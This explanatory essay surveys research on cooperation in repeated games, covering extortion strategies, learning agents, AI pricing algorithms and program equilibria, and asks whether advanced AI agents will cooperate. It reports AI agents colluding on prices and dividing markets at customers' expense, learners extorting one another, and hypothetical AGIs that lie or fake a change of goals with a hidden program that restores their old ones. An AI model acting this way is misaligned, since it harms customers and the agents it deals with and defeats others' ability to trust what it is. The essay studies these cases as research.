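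García and van Veelen found that when players make no errors, no strategy is safe from invasion. At every equilibrium, some mutant that looks harmless opens the way for a second mutant that could not have spread by itself. They simulated populations whose strategies could grow to any length and complexity. These two-step invasions caused more than 80% of the moves between equilibria in populations above 500, and up to all of them in populations of 1,000. They conclude that cooperation will collapse "regardless of how smart strategies are."

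This is a problem for the hopeful argument, which relies on capable agents finding the strategy with the highest payoff. When everyone cooperates, an agent that stops being ready to retaliate gets the same payoff as before, so a capable agent has no better strategy to find. An agent that expected defectors to appear eventually would have a reason to stay ready for them, but the simulated players couldn't anticipate defectors because they only copied what had already succeeded.

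Cooperation may prevail most of the time even if it sometimes collapses. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated games in which the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit, so cooperation brought little net gain. With strong selection, populations of 1,000 were cooperative nearly all the time if between 0.5% and 5% of players tried a random new strategy in each generation. When fewer than 0.01% did, the populations spent more time defecting than cooperating. Populations of 100 did much worse.

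Nowak found that cooperation usually ended when reciprocators drifted toward too much leniency. In a large population, a steady supply of new strategies keeps the community diverse and slows this drift, presumably because lenient players keep meeting others who exploit them. It also shortens periods of defection, because strategies that can end them appear sooner. But in a population of 100, the same supply shortened periods of cooperation.

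### Extortion and generosity

For decades, most researchers assumed that no single player could control the outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some strategies let a player force a fixed relation between the two scores, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Two kinds matter most here. Let s_X and s_Y be the average scores of players X and Y in an endless game, and let χ (chi) be a number above 1 that X chooses.

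Extortion: s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Generosity: s_X − R = χ(s_Y − R)

With χ = 2, an extortionate X earns twice as much above the payoff for mutual defection as Y does. A generous X falls short of the payoff for mutual cooperation by twice as much as Y does. X needs to remember only the last round to enforce either relation. These probabilities of cooperating enforce the two relations with the conventional payoffs.

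| X's strategy (χ = 2) | After both cooperated | After only X cooperated | After only Y cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 7/9 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Generosity | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |

The proof uses a simple fact, which Hilbe and colleagues credit to the mathematician Ethan Akin. Over a long game, X must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. Let v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD be the shares of rounds with each pair of moves, X's move first. For the extortionate strategy, equal switching means

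(2/9)v_CC + v_CD = (2/3)v_DC.

X's average score above P is 2v_CC − v_CD + 4v_DC, and Y's is 2v_CC + 4v_CD − v_DC. Subtracting twice Y's amount from X's leaves −2v_CC − 9v_CD + 6v_DC, which is zero by the equation above. X's amount is therefore twice Y's. Y's behavior affects how often each pair of moves occurs, but it can't change this relation.

The next table shows the average scores per round against four kinds of opponent, with X's score first.

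| Y's strategy | X extorts | X is generous |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.50, 2.25 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Always defect | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| Extortion | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.67, 2.33 |
| Generosity | 2.33, 1.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

The extortioner never scores less than its opponent. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which raises its score from 1 point to 2.25 and gives the extortioner 3.5. An opponent that gradually adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up always cooperating, so extortion works well against an agent that is good at pursuing its own payoff and indifferent to the other player's.

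People often resist extortion. Hilbe and colleagues describe experiments in which participants played against a computer program without knowing it was one. An extortionate program outscored every human opponent, but a generous program earned more on average, because people withheld cooperation from a partner that kept taking the larger share. Participants who knew they were facing a program cooperated equally with both kinds.

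Extortion fails in large populations because extortioners get only 1 point a round from each other, while a generous newcomer among them gets 1.67. In a generous population, residents get 3 points a round from one another. An extortionate newcomer gets only 2.33, even though it outscores each resident it plays.

How much those victories help a mutant depends on the size of the population. Suppose a population of N players contains one mutant of any kind, and everyone else uses the generous strategy with χ = 2. If the mutant falls short of 3 points by d, each resident falls short by 2d in its match with the mutant. But that match is only one of the resident's N − 1 matches, so the resident's average shortfall is 2d/(N − 1). The mutant therefore earns less than the residents whenever N is greater than 3. In a population of two, where a player's only partner is also its only competitor, the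 mutant earns more.

The condition for robustness is slightly stricter, because mutants that spread will start to meet and perhaps cooperate with each other. Stewart and Plotkin proved that a generous strategy of this kind is robust if χ is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it is always below 2, so the strategy in the tables is slightly too generous. They also showed that in a population of more than two players, selection favors replacing any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with itself.

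Stewart and Plotkin then let populations explore all strategies that look back one round. Except in very small populations, the populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Selection therefore strongly favors these strategies, but they don't necessarily dominate all the time, because they are a tiny fraction of all possible strategies. The exact limit on χ assumes an endless game without errors, players who are equally likely to meet any other player, and weak selection, meaning payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. The proof does cover mutants with longer memories.

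### When the payoffs change too

These models keep the payoffs from cooperation fixed, but in practice partners who trust each other often raise the stakes. For example, a supplier whose customer has always paid on time may offer more credit, which makes the relationship more valuable but gives the customer more to gain by not paying.

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 in which payoffs evolved along with strategies. Cooperation started with a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 3. Mutants could have higher or lower values of both, but b always equaled 1.25c + 1.75. The table shows what happens as c and b rise, and its last column gives the limit on forgiveness, 1 − c/b, for an endless game without errors.

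| Cost c | Benefit b | Gain from mutual cooperation, b − c | Ratio b/c | Limit on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.31 |

While most players cooperate, those with higher stakes gain more from it, so higher stakes spread. But each increase also lowers the ratio of benefit to cost, so fewer cooperative strategies can keep defectors from spreading. In the simulations, defection eventually took over, and average payoffs often fell even though the payoff from mutual cooperation had risen.

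Whether cooperation collapses depends on how its costs and benefits change together. Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation survived when the benefit could rise at no extra cost. When costs rose faster than benefits, populations became more cooperative, though for smaller rewards. When exploited players could recover part of what they had lost, the game changed, and players in most populations ended up taking turns cooperating and defecting.

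Population size and the supply of new strategies may also matter. The ratio in these simulations could not fall below 1.25 as the stakes rose, but Nowak's populations of 1,000 cooperated at a lower ratio, about 1.05. Nowak kept payoffs fixed, however, so those results don't show that a larger and more varied population would have kept cooperating as the stakes rose.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues bring many of these findings together by sorting strategies by the payoffs they guarantee. A partner strategy earns R against a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more than R against it. An opponent may outscore the partner, but it would have earned at least as much by cooperating. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent.

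If cooperation brings a large benefit and the game is likely to continue, the partners include grim trigger, tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, and generous tit for tat if q is within its limit. The rivals include constant defection and extortion. Some strategies, such as unconditional cooperation and tit for two tats, are neither. These two never outscore an opponent, but they let it earn more than R.

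In a game with a finite expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner has to earn R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, when it plays a copy of itself, so it never defects first. A rival can't cooperate first, because the opponent might defect in that round and the game might then end with the rival behind, so two rivals defect throughout the game.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolving populations to see which type would prevail, varying one condition at a time. Partners did best when cooperation brought large benefits, populations were large, games were long and errors were rare, while rivals did best in small populations and short games.

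Larger benefits from cooperation allow more strategies to qualify as partners and make it easier for evolution to reach them. In very short games, no strategy qualifies, because too few rounds remain to deter a defector. A small population doesn't change which strategies are partners, but it rewards spite. With only two players, for instance, a constant defector beats a tit for tat player by 14 points to 9, so its strategy is the one to copy, even though two tit for tat players would each have earned 30. Similarly, Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated less when they paid attention to how much their co-players were earning.

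A partner with a longer memory must still punish defection, but it can do so more gradually. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied endless games between players who count how often the other has defected in the last n rounds. To be a partner, such a player must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each defection it remembers. If b is three times c and n is 3, it can cooperate with probability up to 0.89 after one defection, 0.78 after two and 0.67 after three. A player that remembers only one round must drop to 0.67 or lower after one defection. Longer memory therefore allows more patience with an isolated defection, but not with a constant defector. In simulations with memories of one to three rounds, evolution strongly favored partners.

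### A few models in many copies

None of these simulations represents a world in which a few AI models run in millions of copies, so applying their results to one requires inference. Millions of copies don't necessarily make a large population, because copies of one model share a disposition and all change together when its developer changes the model. If success means outdoing a few competing models, the population that matters may have only four or five members, and small populations favor rivals.

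Whether a cooperative disposition lasts depends on how often copies of the same model deal with one another. In a market split equally between two models, one might play tit for tat while the other always defects. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the defecting model wins 14 to 9 if each deals only with the other. If agents meet at random, half of each model's dealings are with its own copies, so the tit for tat model averages (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 points and the defecting model averages (10 + 14)/2 = 12. Cooperation could therefore do well with only two models, as long as each model's copies benefit from cooperating with one another.

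Leniency could also spread much faster than by drift. In the tit for tat example, defection becomes advantageous once more than four-ninths of the population cooperates unconditionally. If half of all agents ran on one model, a single update that made it cooperate unconditionally would push the population past that threshold at once. Having few models might also remove the variety that kept Nowak's large populations from becoming too lenient.

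Unlike blind evolution, developers can test a model against defectors before releasing it, but such tests cover only the kinds of defection that someone thought to include. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) raises the same concern about engineered agents in general: an agent may meet others whose internal design allows moves its own makers didn't consider, and companies are unlikely to fully disclose the details of their commercial agents.

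## Whether better reasoning and learning lead to cooperation

Simulated players that only copy what has worked before can't prepare for a defector they haven't met. An agent that reasons about its partners, or keeps learning while it deals with them, might be able to. The hopeful argument depends on such agents finding cooperation wherever it benefits them, and on more capable agents finding it more often.

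### Competition as a source of cooperators

In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition tends to produce cooperators. Millidge was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander fears that many AI systems will compete so hard that any system with goals beyond surviving and spreading will lose to one without them.

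Millidge replies that humans also evolved under fierce competition, which gave them friendship and kindness because a group whose members help one another is stronger than the same individuals fighting. Anger makes people punish defectors, and envy makes them resist anyone who grows too powerful. Cooperation has also evolved independently many times. Millidge therefore thinks competing AI systems may develop something similar under six conditions.

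| Condition | Why it matters | How advanced AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single agent | One agent may become stronger than all the others together |
| Mutual gains | Agents need a reason to cooperate | Agents that each pursue one narrow goal may have little to trade |
| Policing of defection and deception | Cooperators need protection from cheats | Agents may read one another's internal states, which would make deception very hard |
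| Memory and reputation | A defector faces consequences in later dealings | Agents may remember everyone's conduct indefinitely |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate and coordinate | Agents may exchange internal representations directly instead of using language |
| Limited computation | Agents follow general rules, such as never stealing, because they can't work out every case | Agents may calculate each time whether defecting pays |

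Better policing, memory and communication would all favor cooperation. Millidge also calls forgiving tit for tat the optimal strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The larger tournaments don't support that claim, but the six conditions don't depend on it.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, accept that competition can produce cooperation but doubt that AI agents will meet the conditions for it. Agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or release them through shells that hide who is responsible. Selection also takes time, and the damage may come first. This directly opposes Millidge's view of reputation, because even a perfect memory of past defections is little use against a defector that returns under a new name. Greater capability could improve such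 disguises as well as lengthen memories.

### Intelligence and cooperation among people

If greater capability leads agents to cooperate, more intelligent people should cooperate more when cooperation benefits them. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this with students at the University of Warwick. The students took a Raven test, which measures reasoning with visual patterns. Two days later they played repeated games for money, with a new partner for each game. The researchers put high and low scorers in separate sessions without telling the students the basis for the split.

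In the main prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Their rates then diverged, until the high scorers cooperated between 80% and 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

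Kindness alone doesn't explain why the high scorers cooperated more, because both groups cooperated little when the researchers lowered δ to 0.5, apart from one unusual session. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at that value, since grim trigger needs a δ of only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, but trying it with a stranger is riskier. Suppose some partners reciprocate, as tit for tat does, and the rest always defect. With these payoffs, reciprocating earns more than always defecting if more than about 16% of partners reciprocate when δ is 0.75, or about 38% when δ is 0.5.

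Much of the gap between the groups came from low scorers defecting more often after a round of mutual cooperation, which gained them 2 points immediately but put cooperation in later rounds at risk. Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. In two other games, where breaking a successful pattern brought no immediate gain, the groups kept to the pattern equally well. High scorers also made decisions faster and so got more practice, but practice doesn't explain the whole gap. After similar numbers of rounds, an estimated 21% of high scorers always defected, compared with 43% of low scorers.

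People who scored high on the intelligence test were no more forgiving than low scorers. Both groups nearly always defected after a partner defected, and high scorers did so, if anything, slightly more often. Proto and colleagues suggest that this made high scorers better at teaching their partners to cooperate. In sessions that mixed the two groups, cooperation was higher than among low scorers alone and not significantly different from cooperation among high scorers alone.

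However, when Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players put less trust in partners they knew were less able. AI agents could behave similarly if they know how their partners score on public tests.

In repeated games, it is hard to tell whether players cooperate because they want to or because they expect future rewards. This is easier to tell in a game played once. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009), studied such a game with 1,066 trainee truck drivers at a US company. One player chose whether to send $5 to another, who could send back anything from nothing to $5. The experimenters doubled every amount sent. Each trainee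 made a choice for each role and guessed what the others would do.

Sending the money was a good investment, since those who received $5 sent back an average of $3.73, which was doubled to $7.46. On average, the trainees guessed that only about half of them would send, but 67% did. Trainees with higher IQ scores guessed more accurately. They were also more likely to send, partly because they expected a better return and minded risk less, but some effect of IQ remained when Burks and colleagues allowed for both.

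In the second role, a purely selfish player would have kept everything. Higher-scoring trainees sent back more than lower-scoring trainees if they had received $5, and less if they had received nothing. As in the Warwick experiment, more intelligent players distinguished more sharply between partners who cooperated and partners who didn't. But people who score well on such tests grew up among other people and may simply have learned the norms of reciprocity better, as Burks and colleagues suggest. An AI agent with other goals need not share those norms.

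### Inferring a partner's motives

Tit for tat responds to what a partner did. People also ask why the partner did it, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, gave a version of this ability to a simulated agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff, and it values another player's payoff to the extent that it believes the other player has the same values. With two players, its utility is

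U = (own payoff) + B × (other player's payoff),

where B is the probability it assigns to the other player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who can give up 1 point so that Alice gains 3. Alice has the same choice, and 5% of moves come out as the opposite of what the player chose. Let B be the probability Bob assigns to Alice also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Bob gives if 3B is more than 1, so B must be above one third. He starts with B at 0.5 and assigns 0.25 each to Alice being selfish and Alice always helping.

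Bob updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each type by the chance that this type would make Alice's move. If Alice starts by keeping the money, the results are 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for a reciprocator, 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for someone who always helps and 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 for a selfish player. Dividing the reciprocator's 0.025 by the sum of all three, 0.275, gives a B of 0.09, so Bob stops giving. The table shows what happens after other moves if Bob has not refused Alice before.

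| Alice's moves so far | Probability that Alice is a reciprocator | Probability that Alice is selfish | Bob's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | Give |
| Keep | 0.09 | 0.86 | Keep |
| Give | 0.66 | 0.02 | Give |
| Give, then keep | 0.50 | 0.25 | Give |

Bob stops helping if Alice's first move is a refusal, but overlooks a refusal if she has already helped once. Bob therefore becomes more forgiving as trust in Alice grows, instead of forgiving at a constant rate q. Bob would also count Alice's refusal less heavily against her if Bob had refused first, because a reciprocator might refuse in that situation too.

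Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put this agent into evolving populations with constant defectors, unconditional cooperators, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, an extortioner and Forgiver, which retaliates only once. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type under nearly all the conditions they tried. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down when more than about 10% of moves were errors, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at error rates two to three times as high.

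It also did well when the payoffs and available actions changed every round, which strategies like tit for tat can't handle, but only in games of at least three rounds. In one-time encounters, it could rely on how it had seen partners treat others, if it had seen enough. Mistaken observations did more damage than mistaken actions, because players who have seen different things form different beliefs about who deserves help. Selfish players took over in the one-time encounters once about 7.5% of observations were wrong.

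None of the opponents in these contests set out to deceive. The selfish player, for example, maximizes its immediate payoff and never tries to build a good reputation. Alice, in the example above, could keep Bob giving forever by alternating between giving and keeping, since each gift cancels a refusal in Bob's calculation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did test their agent against every deterministic strategy that looks back one round, including alternation. But the agent in their simulations starts out knowing which types of player it may meet, and a capable exploiter would look for behavior that the agent's designers had left off the list.

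The Bayesian Reciprocator also cares about similar players because its designers built it to. Its success suggests that better reasoning makes a cooperative disposition safer, but not that reasoning would lead a purely self-interested agent to adopt one.

### Learning alongside other learners

Self-interested agents may learn to cooperate. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favors those that bring more reward. The simplest method with several agents is to let each learn independently, treating the others as a fixed part of its surroundings.

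In a prisoner's dilemma this often leads to mutual defection. Untrained agents choose more or less at random, so how they treat a partner hardly affects what the partner does. With the conventional payoffs, defecting against a partner that cooperates half the time earns an average of 3 points a round, while cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and after that neither gains by cooperating alone.

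In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) call these agents naive and contrast them with learning-aware agents, which take account of how their actions change what a partner learns. A naive agent adjusts its strategy after each batch of games and credits an action only with rewards from the same game. A learning-aware agent adjusts only after observing a long series of games, in which its partner adjusts several times, and credits an action with rewards from the later games as well. If retaliating in one game teaches the partner to cooperate in the next, only the learning-aware agent counts this in favor of retaliating.

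At first, learning-aware agents exploit naive learners. Their best strategy is extortion, which means training the naive learner to cooperate while taking the larger share. But when two learning-aware agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues concluded that cooperation needs both kinds of partner, because naive learners make extortion more rewarding than plain defection, and other learning-aware agents then turn extortion into cooperation.

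A Google team that included Meulemans later got the same result without separating agents into two kinds. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, which are networks that predict what comes next from what has happened so far. These models can adapt to an opponent during a game without any change to their weights. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against randomly generated strategies that responded only to the previous round. It had to work out what kind of opponent it faced from that opponent's moves.

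These agents learned to cooperate with one another. But they learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the random strategies or told the agents at the start of each game who their opponent was.

To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained one agent against the random strategies alone, and it learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. They then stopped training that agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative. So the agents' readiness to adapt left them open to extortion but also made cooperation possible. When a label identifies the opponent as another learner, an agent has less need to adapt to the opponent's behavior, so the opponent can influence it less.

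Being able to identify one another helps agents reward partners for past behavior, but in this experiment it removed the need to pay attention to that behavior. This complicates the common idea that agents cooperate better if they can identify one another.

The result may also depend on the agents' limited abilities. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues considered long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to count the rounds, and could then stop cooperating in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back toward the first.

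### Pricing algorithms

The clearest example of self-interested programs learning both to cooperate and to forgive comes from pricing. Two sellers are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they both earn more when both charge a high price, but each could take the other's customers by charging less. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated such markets with sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates its estimates after every round.

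As Trivedi and colleagues note, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When Calvano and colleagues then made one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both gradually returned to high prices over the following rounds. They had learned to punish a defection for a limited time and then forgive it.

A simplified version with two prices shows why a short punishment can be enough. With the conventional payoffs, a seller that undercuts its rival gains T − R = 2 points once. If both then charge the low price for k rounds before returning to the high one, it loses R − P = 2 points in each of those rounds. Undercutting doesn't pay if

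2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54. Punishing forever lowers the requirement only to 0.50. Sellers that change their prices many times a day have a δ close to 1, so short price wars are enough to deter them from undercutting each other.

More advanced programs have learned similar behavior. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents based on language models set prices above the competitive level on their own, and others in which such agents divided markets among themselves. They also cite a proof that Q-learners trained against themselves can learn to collude in repeated social dilemmas. Independent learning therefore doesn't always end in defection. They argue that the outcome depends on the structure of the game, the training method and the starting conditions.

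These results support the premise that agents that learn well can find ways to cooperate, although here they do so at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues, however, use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones, so they count collusion as a failure of cooperation. When they predict that advanced AI will be uncooperative, they partly mean that it will produce more collusion like this.

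### Agents trained on a fixed world

That prediction rests on how developers usually build AI systems. They train the systems on fixed text, reward them according to fixed models of what people like, and measure them with fixed tests. None of these changes in response to what the system does. Trivedi and colleagues call the approach solipsistic, after the philosophical view that only one's own mind is certain to exist.

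In a hypothetical scenario set on a Friday evening in 2027, three competing booking systems in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, even though every system has performed its own task perfectly.

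The argument behind the example is that exploiting a pattern in other agents' behavior gives them a reason to change it. The more thoroughly an agent exploits the pattern, the stronger that reason is, so a more capable agent can undermine its own success faster. Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable agent may not foresee these reactions, because no past data describe a world that already contains it. Others may also react to its predictions, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to work through.

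These are serious obstacles for an agent that has to predict everything in advance, but less so for one that keeps learning. Experiments by Weis and colleagues partly support this argument. An agent they trained only against fixed strategies became good at finding the best reply, and the next learner extorted it. But learners trained only against each other ended up defecting, and cooperation in these experiments required training against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners.

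Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems among other agents that respond to them strategically. Their case against the hopeful argument therefore applies only to agents that gained their skill in an environment that never reacted to them, and developers could change that environment.

### Disposition or calculation

If training produces an agent that cooperates, the agent may do so because it cares about its partners or about keeping its word, or because it has calculated that cooperating gives it a higher payoff. These two kinds of agent can behave identically for a long time. With a grim trigger partner and the conventional payoffs, both cooperate when δ is 0.9. If δ falls to 0.4, perhaps because one of the players will soon leave the market, the calculating agent defects and the caring agent continues to cooperate.

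Millidge concedes that very capable agents may decide by calculation whether to cooperate. People follow rules like "thou shalt not steal" because they can't work out the consequences of every theft, but an agent with enough computing power could do without such rules. A society of these agents could still cooperate and look like a civilization while its members carried on "the endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect". Millidge adds that they may find it is never optimal to defect.

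One commenter on the talk pointed out that dropping a cooperative habit doesn't require great intelligence. People constantly drop habits that stop being useful, just as anyone who puts on high heels immediately walks differently. On this view, cooperation reliably survives a change in incentives only if an agent values its partner for the partner's own sake.

Calculating agents also have a problem with trust, since a partner that can predict when they will defect may defect first. An agent could then do better by its own standards if it could no longer take advantage of others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities, might change its own goals for this reason.

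In one of their examples, an AGI promises Alice a reward for being nice. Alice foresees that the AGI would gain nothing by giving her the reward once she had been nice, so she is mean instead. If the AGI first changes its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking promises, and lets Alice see the change, she believes the promise and is nice. The AGI then ends up better off, even by the standard of its old goals.

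This goes against a common view in AI safety, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If Miller and colleagues are right, competition among capable agents would favor some goals over others. They argue that an AGI would usually change its goals only if three conditions hold:

1. It expects to do better by its old goals if it changes them.
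2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

The second condition does not hold for an agent so powerful that it has nothing to fear from others and little to gain from their help. This matches Millidge's requirement that agents have roughly equal power.

The third is the hardest to satisfy, because the agent would do better still if it only appeared to change. It might, for example, hide a program that later restores its old goals. Partners would look for evidence that is hard to fake, but greater capability makes agents better at faking evidence as well as checking it. The ability to change goals also makes reputation less effective at discouraging broken promises, because an agent that breaks one can rebuild trust by changing itself again.

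Even when all three conditions hold, the new goals need not be kind or forgiving. A taste for costly revenge can deter attacks, so an agent may benefit from acquiring one. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary partner, but two such agents negotiating with each other will get nothing. Grim trigger can deter a partner when tit for tat is too mild to do so, so an agent choosing a disposition to deter others may choose one that never forgives.

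An agent wouldn't always choose to be honest, either. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that defends a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AGI that can't lie will tell attackers when the castle is strong, so they will take its silence as a sign of weakness. They leave the strong castle alone and destroy the weak one. If the AGI can lie, attackers learn nothing from what it says and always raid the surrounding fields instead. Suppose the AGI loses 20 points in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. It then loses 50 on average if it can't lie, but only 20 if it can.

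An earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describes a scenario of extreme competition. Many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Every day, each AGI plays a game like the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, and it can arrange cooperation only by showing that partner the right goals. The more of its goals an AGI devotes to being an attractive partner, the more resources it gets. Each AGI therefore gradually gives up what it originally wanted, until the survivors care about almost nothing except influencing others.

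This is close to what Millidge predicts, since competition produces agents that can cooperate but strips away nearly everything else they valued. This outcome occurs only if the AGIs fail to agree on a limit. An agreement would itself be a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Miller and colleagues are unsure whether the AGIs could keep it.

An agent might also hesitate to change its goals even once, because one change can lead to another. In another example from Miller and colleagues, one AGI wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Then they meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The first AGI has chosen,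 in two reasonable steps, to work against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that conflicted with its original goal, but partners have less reason to trust an agent whose original goal still limits how it can change.

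## Cooperation through readable code, similarity, mediators and contracts

In the example from Miller and colleagues, Alice trusts the AGI because she can see its new goals before she acts. An agent that can inspect how a partner makes decisions can base its own choice on what it sees, even if the two will meet only once. People can inspect each other's decision-making only roughly, but a program's owner can publish its code for anyone to read or run.

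Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the idea with two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system and about to give away its last $10,000. Each fund values a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one pays for climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and since no money remains for a second round, neither fund can reward or punish the other later.

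### Programs that read each other

If both funds publish their code, they play a program game. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but two researchers had already described the simplest cooperative program in the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects.

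With the conventional payoffs, two players who submit this program get 3 points each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. The deviating player cannot get the temptation payoff of 5, because the other program reads the changed code before it acts. Unlike grim trigger, this program does not need a later round to punish a deviation.

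Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided no player gets less than its secure payoff. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the conventional payoffs, they average 1.8 and 3.8 points. The exploited player accepts this because any other program would lead to mutual defection and 1 point. Like repetition, readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that it will happen or be fair.

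The copy-only program is also very fragile. Both programs defect if one player's code contains an extra space or comment, or if it words the same rule differently, as in "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two charitable funds could hardly submit identical programs, since each needs code for its own causes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

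### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever acts.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no other program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

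It is less obvious that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The proof that they cooperate uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S.

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate.
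2. Each FairBot would find in it a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
3. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove that if their cooperation is provable, they do cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, their cooperation is provable.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The claim "if it is provable, it is true" is harder to prove about a statement than it sounds. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove the claim only about statements that it can also prove outright. For example, if the system could prove the claim about "0 = 1", it would have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible.

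FairBot has to search for a proof that the other program cooperates. If it instead cooperated unless it found a proof that the other program defects, the same five steps would lead it to defect against its own copy.

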